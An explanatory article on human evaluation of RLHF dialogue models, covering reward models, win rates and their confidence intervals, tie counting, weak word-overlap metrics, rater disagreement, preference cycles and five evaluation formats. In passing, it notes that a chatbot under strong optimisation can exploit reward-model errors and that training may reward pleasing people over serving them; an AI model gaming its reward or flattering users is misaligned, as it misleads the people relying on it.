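# Human evaluation of RLHF dialogue models: small samples and the difficulty of measuring general dialogue quality

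## What a human evaluation of a chatbot is, and why RLHF depends on it

In a human evaluation of a chatbot, people judge the quality of its replies. Typically a rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker) reads replies from two systems and picks the better one, and the researchers report how often each system won. Claims that one chatbot is more helpful or more pleasant to talk to than another are often based on this count.

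The count matters especially for chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF adjusts a language model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Because the goal is output that people prefer, asking people is the most direct way to check whether the training worked.

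### How RLHF works

Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as performing a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the program's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign scores that predicted these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the program to earn high scores. About an hour of human time was enough for the backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical grades because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks.

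The network that does the scoring is the reward model. It turns scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

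OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to general written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine outputs make 36), and the researchers fitted the reward model to the pairs.
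3. The chatbot answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the chatbot towards higher-scoring ones. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1, since a chatbot under strong optimisation can exploit errors in the reward model.

In step 3, the reward model scores the chatbot's responses in place of the contractors, and it predicts human preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers' choices and tested them on other labelers, the models predicted about 70% of the new labelers' choices. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. A rising reward score during training is therefore only indirect evidence of what people prefer, and finding out whether they like the finished chatbot requires asking them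 again.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside instruction fine-tuning (step 1 above) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert assigns style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences to preference training. A program cannot mark these right or wrong as it can a mathematics answer.

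### Labels that train and judgements that test

An RLHF project uses human judgements twice, as labels for training the reward model and as a test of the finished chatbot. The two tasks can look identical because in both a person reads two answers and picks one, and sometimes the same person does both.

At OpenAI, largely the same team of about 40 contractors produced the training data for InstructGPT and carried out the main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues separated training from evaluation in other ways. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts did not appear in the training data. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training labels, repeated the comparison and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the regular contractors. OpenAI also instructed labelers to put helpfulness first when they made training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness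 first in the final evaluation.

At Anthropic, the same human choices could be used for both training and evaluation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with an assistant that offered two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, the worker chose the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices. When the two replies came from different models, the choices also showed which model people preferred, and the researchers included these comparisons in the training set.

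Errors in human judgements affect training and testing differently. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, yet the training worked. The first portion of their data alone held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and random errors partly cancel in a set of that size. A test may contain a few hundred judgements, and its whole conclusion depends on one percentage. A bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, does not cancel in either training or testing.

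### One test from start to finish

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a crowdworker compares two chatbots during a conversation. The worker receives two sentences about a character to play and opens with a fixed "Hi!". Each chatbot produces a reply, and the worker sees the two replies in random order so that neither chatbot benefits from always appearing first. The worker answers a question such as "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" and writes a short reason for the choice. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, the worker writes the next message, and the process repeats until each side has taken six turns. The researchers add up the choices over many conversations.

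Some tests don't involve live conversation. Ouyang and colleagues took written prompts from OpenAI's customers, generated an answer from each model and gave the answers to labelers, who had to guess what the customer had wanted. This is quicker to organise, but the labelers judging the answers are not the customers who needed them.

Both designs produce a win rate, the share of pairwise judgements that favour a given model. If 100 raters each make one choice and 58 prefer model B to model A, B's win rate is 58%. Repeating the study with the same raters or another 100 would probably give a slightly different number, and a confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. For a share p from n independent judgements, the usual approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 0.58 ± 0.097, or about 48% to 68%. Over many studies, about 95% of intervals computed this way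 would contain the true win rate.

The interval from 48% to 68% includes 50%, so the result is compatible with raters having no preference, but it is also compatible with B winning two times out of three. That raters preferred B is true of these 100 people but unproven for anyone else. The number of judgements needed to tell whether raters in general prefer B depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists.

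In the InstructGPT evaluation, by contrast, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points, so the whole interval is well above 50%. But the difference between those two models was very large. Closer comparisons look more like the invented example. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant's part, and crowdworkers preferred the trained chatbot's responses about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues asked readers to interpret this with caution because they did not believe the comparison necessarily represented performance on real tasks, a concern separate from sample size.

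Some papers convert win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo points. The conversion adds no information and doesn't reduce the uncertainty. In Elo points, the interval above runs from roughly 10 points behind to 130 points ahead.

A win rate depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose the 100 raters can also answer "about the same", and 48 choose B, 32 choose A and 20 choose neither. B's win rate is 58% if researchers count each tie as half a win, 60% if they drop the ties, and 48% if they keep ties in the total but don't count them as wins. Studies treat ties differently, in training data as well as in tests. Christiano and colleagues counted an "equally good" answer as half a preference for each option when they fitted their reward model,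 and discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare. Bai and colleagues excluded from their datasets every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. The live test of Smith and colleagues allows no ties, so a rater who sees no difference must still pick one of the two options.

Raters can also judge one model at a time on a Likert scale, a fixed numerical scale such as 1 to 5, and researchers then compare the average scores. Smith and colleagues used 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation, and Ouyang and colleagues used 1 to 7 for the overall quality of a single response. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) is a small recent example, in which two people rated replies in 20 dialogues from 1 to 5. The replies that people had originally written averaged 3.85, clearly above the two systems, which averaged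 2.83 and 2.45. The 0.38-point difference between the systems was not statistically significant.

### Why dialogue has no answer key

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so automatic scoring would be far more convenient. This is possible for some kinds of conversation. If a customer wants a plane ticket, for example, a program can check whether the system booked the right flight. Open-domain dialogue, which is conversation with no fixed topic or task, has no comparable test. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that it has no natural reward. Developers have used the length of conversations and the frequency of return visits as substitutes, but Roller and colleagues think these measure how habit-forming a system is rather than the quality of the interaction.

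Researchers therefore borrowed scores from neighbouring fields. BLEU, designed for machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that an output shares with a reference text written by a person, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, is similar, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. These word-overlap scores make sense when correct outputs resemble one another, as two good translations of a sentence often do, but good replies to the same message can be very different. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is also a good reply, but its BLEU score is 0.

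Liu and colleagues then measured how well the automatic scores matched human ratings. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated five candidate replies for each of 20 casual Twitter conversations and 20 technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, a total of 100 replies per collection. After excluding two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others', the researchers compared the human ratings with the automatic scores by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On Twitter, the best variant of BLEU reached 0.36, METEOR 0.19 and ROUGE 0.12. On Ubuntu, no automatic score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves, the ratings from the two halves correlated at about 0.95.

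That last figure slightly overstates how well people agree, because each half averages about a dozen raters and averaging removes individual quirks. Single raters agreed only moderately. Each collection also has only twenty conversations, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Later work has nonetheless found the same pattern. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations below 0.4 between word-overlap scores and human ratings on three dialogue datasets. Zhang and Traum show the opposite error, in which a bad reply scores well. If the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", a reply that changes only "Yes" to "No" contradicts it but earns a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. They also note that many recent dialogue papers still report such scores as their main result.

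Human evaluation became the standard largely because the alternatives failed in this way. Smith and colleagues call it both the gold standard and an open problem. Language models now do much of the routine scoring that people once did, but Lambert observes that people are still needed to create the benchmarks and to establish the correct labels for checking the models' scores.

### Three questions to ask of a test

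If a paper reports that raters preferred its RLHF chatbot to an older one, the value of that result depends on whether the test measured the right thing, whether it was precise enough, and whether the paper gives enough detail for readers to judge both.

A precise measurement is easy to mistake for a relevant one. Liu and colleagues also examined automatic scores that compare the meanings of words instead of the words themselves. On the Ubuntu conversations, a neural model scored 0.65 on one of these measures and a simple search method scored 0.57, with margins of error of only 0.003. Yet the scores had no significant correlation with what people thought of the replies. Human tests can fail in the same way. If ten thousand raters choose the more appealing next reply, they will measure the appeal of next replies very precisely, but that may not be the same as the quality of a conversation.

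The hypothetical test of 100 raters has the other weakness, an imprecise result. Its question may be good, but its confidence interval runs from a slight loss to a clear win.

If a paper reports only that "60% preferred model B," the figure could come from 60 wins in 100 forced choices or from the 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 discarded ties described above. Readers also cannot tell from it whether the people who judged the chatbot were the same people whose choices had trained it.

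## Why general dialogue quality is hard to define and measure

A win rate measures how often people preferred one chatbot over another. Researchers usually draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that the winner is better at conversation. That conclusion is justified only if the win rate has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health, even though weight affects health. Conversation quality is hard to measure because people want different things from a conversation.

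Roller and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that people would, on average, rather talk to than another person. It would need to be knowledgeable, consistent, empathetic and inoffensive, among other things, but they did not know how to balance these traits. Someone who mentions a bad day at work may want sympathy, advice or a change of subject. Roller and colleagues did not settle how to weigh empathy against informing or entertaining, or whether the right balance differs from person to person. They also gave an example of how some traits can conflict. Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, may have been engaging, but in a way that forced its removal.

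### Dividing quality into parts

Researchers often replace the question of whether a chatbot is good with several narrower ones. When Google tested its Meena chatbot in 2020, raters judged whether each reply made sense at that point in the conversation and whether it was specific, meaning it would not fit just any conversation. Google needed the second question because "I don't know" makes sense after almost any message. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific, so a chatbot could score well and still be dull, rude or wrong.

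Other studies ask about engagingness (how well a chatbot holds the user's interest) and humanness (how much it resembles a person). A chatbot can have one without the other. Roller and colleagues wanted people to enjoy talking to their chatbot and did not mind if everyone could tell it was a machine.

RLHF developers more often speak of helpfulness and harmlessness. These conflict whenever a user asks for something dangerous, since a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Which one takes priority can change even within one project, as it did between InstructGPT's training and its final evaluation.

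Asking people for their priorities helps only a little. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate the importance of chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the scale. The participants then talked to chatbots and rated how well their favourite had performed on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with their stated priorities, although Kirk and colleagues caution that the task design may be partly responsible.

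Models also rank differently on different parts of quality. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare pairs of chatbots drawn from 28 models. They used a pilot study to identify four dimensions of quality and added a question about the overall winner. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning, but eighth for both communication style and how smoothly it interacted. The data do not determine how to combine these results into a single score.

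### Counting errors

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tries to avoid vague ratings by counting specific behaviours. In its method, ABC-Eval, a rater reads a conversation and marks whether each chatbot turn shows one of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said or getting common knowledge wrong. Raters first practise on three conversations with known answers, and only those who make few mistakes on the last one may continue.

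The test of the method used 400 conversations of about 30 turns each, which 46 undergraduates held with four chatbots. The students rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including overall quality, and chose the better conversation in each pair. Paid raters then evaluated the same conversations using ABC-Eval, Likert ratings of whole dialogues and single turns, and pairwise comparisons.

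Raters agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons, which may be partly due to the practice sessions. The labels also predicted the students' own judgements of quality better overall. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency generally predicted these judgements better than ratings of the same qualities did, and common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors.

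With the labels, it could also take fewer conversations to tell the chatbots apart. Finch and colleagues used 32 conversations with each of four chatbots and counted how many of the six possible pairs differed on each measure at the 5% significance level. Five pairs differed in their rate of self-contradictions, two in a 1-to-5 rating of the dialogue's consistency, and one in a pairwise choice on consistency. The comparison somewhat favours the labels, because each conversation supplies about 15 labelled turns but only one rating of the whole.

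Factual errors distinguished all six pairs of chatbots but poorly predicted how the students judged a conversation. A student who did not recognise a false statement could not have marked the chatbot down for it, so this result does not show that factual errors don't matter. Finch and colleagues tested the other measures against the students' overall judgements, which have the same problem of construct validity as any other judgements.

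ABC-Eval is therefore better at identifying what is wrong with a chatbot than at scoring it overall. Finch and colleagues accept that a single rating of the whole dialogue may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and they recommend the labels as an addition. The labels took a median of about 15 minutes per dialogue, against about 3 minutes for the dialogue ratings. Their chatbots, selected in 2021, violated common sense in roughly 15–20% of turns. Errors that common are easy to count, but evaluating a chatbot that rarely makes them would require many more conversations or a different list of errors.

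### Experts and non-experts

Raters can also disagree because they know different amounts about chatbots. For *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) collected ratings of the same 400 conversations from four groups: the 46 students who had taken part in them, 8 students who had not, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers. The smaller groups did not rate every conversation.

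Finch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha between groups rarely exceeded 0.5. For overall quality, it was 0.51 between the developers and the outside students, but 0.23 between the crowdworkers and the students who had held the conversations. Among the crowdworkers themselves it was 0.29, compared with 0.61 among the developers. Some of the questions made disagreement likely. To rate engagingness, for example, raters had to judge both whether replies were engaging and whether they fulfilled the user's goals.

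Raters can disagree about individual conversations and still rank chatbots similarly, because their disagreements can cancel out in the averages. Finch and colleagues cite an earlier result from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, in which average ratings by users and by Amazon employees ranked 15 chatbots similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. In their own study, Likert ratings by students and by crowdworkers showed differences of similar size between the chatbots. Developers saw larger differences than either group, and Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what laypeople think.

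Three developers are too few to show how experts in general behave, but the advice is sensible because the right raters depend on the question. For example, a doctor is a better judge than a patient of whether medical advice is correct, but a worse judge of whether it was understandable.

### Which conversations and which people

Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 live conversations with 21 models available in late 2023. Participants held some conversations about anything they liked, some about their values and some about controversial subjects. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in the unrestricted conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Neither result is more correct than the other, so which model ranks highest overall depends partly on the mixture of topics the researcher chooses.

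Rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the preference scores were spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Participants also discussed different topics, which may have contributed to the shifts. But the broader finding that tastes vary does not depend on any one shift. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% probability of being a participant's favourite among the answers shown, usually four.

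The newer and much larger study by Petrova and colleagues found that age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so their ranks would shift somewhat by chance. But chance should affect groups of similar size about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why ranks shifted nearly twice as much for age as for politics. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to such samples. They have released the data, so others can check the result.

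Both studies could only record preferences among the answers the models gave. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined what this leaves out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular outlook. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression. The models' scores covered only 41% of the range of the people's scores.

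If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and both chatbots offer secular comfort, a rater who wanted a religious answer still has to choose one or declare a tie. The resulting win rate shows which answer that rater found less unsatisfactory. The 41% figure depends on the two value scales that Zhang and colleagues used and on a language model that classified the answers with 80–91% accuracy, but raters face the same limitation in any comparison between similar models.

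### Weighting the dimensions

Even when the conversations and the raters are fixed, someone has to decide how much each quality counts. If a study leaves this to the raters, their different priorities can produce a result that no ranking represents correctly. Suppose 300 raters each judge all three pairs of models A, B and C, where A is the most accurate, B the warmest and C the briefest.

| What the group values most | Raters | Order of preference |
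|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 130 | A, B, C |
| Warmth | 90 | B, C, A |
| Brevity | 80 | C, A, B |

The accuracy and brevity groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 210 to 90. The accuracy and warmth groups prefer B to C, so B beats C by 220 to 80. But the warmth and brevity groups prefer C to A, so C beats A by 170 to 130. The raters as a whole therefore have a preference cycle, even though each rater's own order is consistent. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

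A leaderboard does not show the cycle. A wins 340 of its 600 comparisons (57%), B wins 310 (52%) and C wins 250 (42%), so A comes first and C last, even though 57% of the raters prefer C to A. Averaging the places that raters give each model produces the same order. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent the cycle either, because it gives each model one score. If A scores above B and B above C, it has to predict that A beats C.

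If the groups were the same size, each model would win half of its comparisons. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie, as if raters had no preference, even though they would favor one model over the other by two to one in every pair.

These numbers are invented, and real raters may seldom disagree in the particular way that produces a cycle. But readers can check for a cycle only if a study reports the result for each pair of models, and they can explain it only if the study also reports results by group. Petrova and colleagues estimated separate adjustments for age, ethnic and political groups and weighted them by census figures. This makes the weight of each group explicit, although each model still receives a single score within a group.

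### One reply and a whole conversation

Many tests show raters only one reply from each model. Roller and colleagues point out that such a test cannot detect a chatbot that repeats itself from one turn to the next, which people strongly dislike. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) gives an invented example in which a beginner's program plays no sound. One model explains that variable names must be consistent, and the other says which two names to compare. Both answers are correct. When the beginner doesn't understand, the first model restates the principle while the second gives step-by-step instructions, which makes the difference in usefulness much clearer.

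In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured how far performance on single prompts carries over to conversations. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of single replies, and added related questions and answers before them to make conversations of up to eight user turns. The last request was the same in both versions and could be understood without the earlier turns. GPT-4.1 then compared each reply with an older GPT-4 model's reply to the prompt alone.

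OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat had a win rate of 88.5% on single prompts and 83.5% in conversations. GPT-5.2's fell only from 83.5% to 82.1%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 5 points to 1.4. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's reply in conversation with its own reply to the single prompt. For nine of the ten models, the judge preferred the single-prompt reply more often.

In a training experiment, an early version of the open model Olmo 3 7B scored 23.9% on single prompts and 10.0% in conversations. After further training on 10,000 synthetic conversations, it scored 25.1% and 24.1%, respectively. The single-prompt test alone would have shown almost no difference between two versions that scored very differently in conversation.

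These are a language model's judgements of artificial conversations, so they do not establish how much people would notice. The test may also understate the problem because the older GPT-4 model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. The tested model wrote only the last reply, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used human raters and more natural material. Professional writers composed conversations averaging about 11 turns on tasks such as planning a trip or following a recipe. Models proposed each next turn, and five raters compared each proposal with what the writer had written. In pilot studies, raters could not consistently say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked only whether a reply was reasonable. The resulting ratings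 can identify bad replies but cannot rank two good ones. Because every conversation followed the writer's script, this study also did not test how models continue from their own earlier replies.

In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants held real conversations of at least three turns, with a median of six. Each message went to both models at once, which kept the comparison fair, although a follow-up question about one model's answer may not fit the other's. Even these conversations were too short to show whether a chatbot stays consistent over weeks of use.

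### When an overall preference is enough

Some decisions do not require a definition of dialogue quality. For example, a company choosing between two models for its customers can have a sample of them hold their usual kinds of conversation with both and ask which model they would rather use. Each customer decides how much accuracy, warmth or brevity matters. With only two models, the majority preferences also cannot form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

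People seem able to pick an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues recorded ties in only 10% of judgements about the overall winner, compared with 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. The low tie rate shows that people were willing to choose, but not that they would make the same choice again. The 65% may mean that the models were equally safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. Either way, the company would need a separate safety evaluation. It would also need to consider whether customers prefer something that is bad for them, especially when training has rewarded a model for pleasing people.

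The people who rate a model have to be representative of the people who will use it. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of participants choosing a model for everyone, and found that small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose well for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white participants worse off than the choices of a representative group of 100 did.

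Judgments of dialogue quality also apply only to the group that made them. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Companies serving these two groups could reasonably choose different models.

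## Ways of asking people to judge a conversation, and what each detects

Two studies of the same chatbots with similar raters can report different win rates because the result also depends on when raters judge and what they see. Raters can judge every reply (per-turn evaluation) or the whole conversation once (per-dialogue evaluation), and they can rate one model alone or choose between two. Combining these options gives four formats. In a fifth, raters compare conversations that each model held with itself.

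### The five formats

In **single-model per-turn** evaluation, the rater chats with one chatbot and labels each reply as it arrives. Smith and colleagues asked workers to mark whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. A conversation with six replies produces six yes-or-no labels for each quality, and a model's score for a quality is the percentage of its replies marked as having it. Researchers can see where a conversation went wrong, but a reply that repeats an earlier one may still be marked as having the quality.

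**Single-model per-dialogue** evaluation uses the same kind of conversation but asks for one rating at the end, usually on a Likert scale. The rater can consider repetition and contradictions but has to remember them, and each conversation yields only one number per question. Smith and colleagues collected the labels and the final rating in the same session, which they acknowledge may have made the two sets of results more alike.

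In **pairwise per-turn** evaluation, the rater chooses between two models' replies to each message. Both models continue from the chosen reply, so they share a single conversation history. This may hide a model's tendency to contradict itself, because the other model wrote some of the earlier replies.

**Pairwise per-dialogue** evaluation gives the judgement to people who took no part in the conversations. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, set out the procedure that Smith and colleagues later used:

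1. Researchers collect conversations between people and model A, and between people and model B.
2. A new rater sees one conversation from each model side by side. The models' turns appear in colour and the human partners' turns in grey, so that the rater concentrates on the models.
3. The rater answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and has to pick one of the two.
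4. Researchers count the choices over many pairs of conversations.

Researchers can store and reuse the conversations, so they can compare a new chatbot with an old one without anyone chatting with the old one again.

In **self-chat**, the model writes both sides of the conversation. This is much cheaper than having people talk to the model, and raters compare the results as they would compare conversations with people. But no user asks for clarification, changes the subject or objects to an answer, so raters see only how the model behaves without a user's guidance.

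### How well ACUTE-Eval and self-chat work

To check whether the display favoured one side, Li and colleagues showed raters two conversations with the same model. The raters' choices were close to 50–50 on all three questions they tried. The researchers also screened workers with a first task that compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and discarded the work of anyone who preferred the chatbot.

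Li and colleagues also tried 13 wordings of their questions, with about 20 answers for each. When they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, 87% chose the same speaker. When they asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 70% did. With so few answers, a gap of this size could be due to chance, and each task used one hand-picked pair of conversations. They also note that agreement does not guarantee that raters understood a question as intended. Smith and colleagues adopted the preferred wordings almost unchanged.

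ACUTE-Eval detected more differences than Likert ratings in some comparisons and fewer in others. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval found a significant difference between the speakers in 8 pairs, and the published Likert ratings did so in 6. In small talk, Likert ratings of engagingness were available for 9 pairs and differed significantly in 5. ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in only 3 of these pairs when the models had talked to people, but in all 9 when they had talked to themselves.

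Self-chat can separate models clearly and still rank them in the wrong order. When the models talked with people, one from Hugging Face beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons. In self-chat it won only 26%, because its conversations with itself quickly degenerated. The other models ranked in the same order with both methods. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise caution about its conclusions.

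Some evidence suggests that ACUTE-Eval results are repeatable. *LEGOEval* (2021), which presents software for running such tests, describes a repeat of an earlier comparison between Facebook's BlenderBot and Google's Meena. Of 114 judgements, 72% favoured BlenderBot as the partner for a long conversation, compared with 75% originally. BlenderBot's lead over Meena was large, however, and a repeat with two similar models would be a harder test.

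### One set of models in all five formats

Smith and colleagues compared all five formats on four models from the BlenderBot project. The main model had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Its developers had trained it on Reddit discussions, fine-tuned it on purpose-built dialogues and required each reply to have at least 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other three each differed from it in one respect. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had no fine-tuning on dialogues.

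The researchers asked about preference, humanness and interestingness, and expected the main model to win each time. To compare the single-model formats with the others, they repeatedly drew one random rating for each of two models and counted how often the main model's was higher. The table gives its win rates on the preference question.

| The main model against | Pairwise per-turn | Pairwise per-dialogue, chats with people | Pairwise per-dialogue, self-chat | Single-model per-turn | Single-model per-dialogue |
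|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| The small version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| The version without fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

When models differ in reply length, the results depend on whether the format is pairwise or single-model. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers tend to prefer longer replies, and that differences in length are much easier to see side by side. The reasons workers gave fit this explanation. Those who chose the longer replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones often used "simple", "short" and "direct".

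The pairwise per-turn format best detects the effect of fine-tuning. Replies from the model without fine-tuning generally made less sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to workers who have just written a message and see a better reply next to the bad one, but less obvious to someone reading two finished conversations. The gap between the two formats was even wider on the humanness question, at 93% per turn and 54% among people who read the conversations.

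However, the pairwise per-turn raters not only judged every reply but also took part in the conversation, whereas the pairwise per-dialogue raters only read it. The single-model ratings help separate these two effects. Workers who chatted with one model and rated it at the end judged whole conversations, as the readers did, but gave the fine-tuned model an equivalent win rate of 73% on humanness, compared with the readers' 54%. Taking part may therefore matter as much as judging each reply.

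Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, also found that participants and outsiders judge conversations differently. When expert annotators read 60 of the participants' conversations, their judgments agreed only moderately with those of the participants (0.44 to 0.51).

The per-dialogue formats did slightly better at comparing model sizes, and Smith and colleagues suggest this may be because subtle differences show only over a whole conversation. There is too little data to show this. The 49% comes from about 39 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 33% to 65%. That range includes every other figure in the row, so all five formats could be measuring the same small preference.

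Smith and colleagues also tried mixing pairwise per-turn and self-chat judgements in a ratio of one to five. On preference, the mixture gave 80% for length, 54% for size and 69% for fine-tuning, well below the 93%. They conclude that no format is best for every comparison, and that three pairs of models are too few to show which format suits which kind of difference.

### How scoring changes the win rate

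The 93% also depends on how the researchers turned choices into a win rate. Suppose a worker prefers model A in three of five turns. If every turn counts equally, A scores 60% for that conversation. Under winner-takes-all scoring, A wins the conversation, and its win rate is the share of conversations in which it won more turns than the other model.

If a worker independently prefers A with probability p at each turn, the chance that A wins at least three turns out of five is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². This is 50% for p = 0.5, but about 96% for p = 0.82. Smith and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The same choices gave the fine-tuned model 82% of individual turns and 93% of conversations. The 93% is therefore not directly comparable with the 70% from readers. If each turn counts equally, the gap shrinks from 23 points to 12.

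Smith and colleagues also left out the first turn, which was usually a greeting. In the comparison of model sizes, the main model won only 26% of first turns on the preference question, possibly because it replied with "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small model. Excluding the first turn raised its overall win rate from 48% to 52%.

After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues selected the turns and scoring method that best separated the models. Ignoring greetings is reasonable because they reveal little about a chatbot, but the researchers could make these choices after the fact because they already had an expected winner. In a study meant to find the better model, choosing this way could decide the outcome, so researchers need to settle the scoring before they collect the data.

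### Whether a higher win rate means a more sensitive test

Smith and colleagues treat a format as more sensitive if it gives the expected winner a higher win rate, but a high win rate can also be unstable. To check this, they divided their data into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. Winner-takes-all scoring counts each conversation as one result instead of five, so the standard deviation of the pairwise per-turn win rate rose from 10 to 18 points in the length comparison and from 8 to 24 in the size comparison.

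A fairer comparison divides the preference margin (the win rate minus 50%) by this variation. The table does this with win rates averaged over the three questions. Higher values mean the expected winner's lead is larger relative to the variation.

| The main model against | Pairwise per-turn, each turn counted | Pairwise per-turn, winner-takes-all | Self-chat | Single-model per-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
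| The version with shorter replies | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| The small version | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The version without fine-tuning | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
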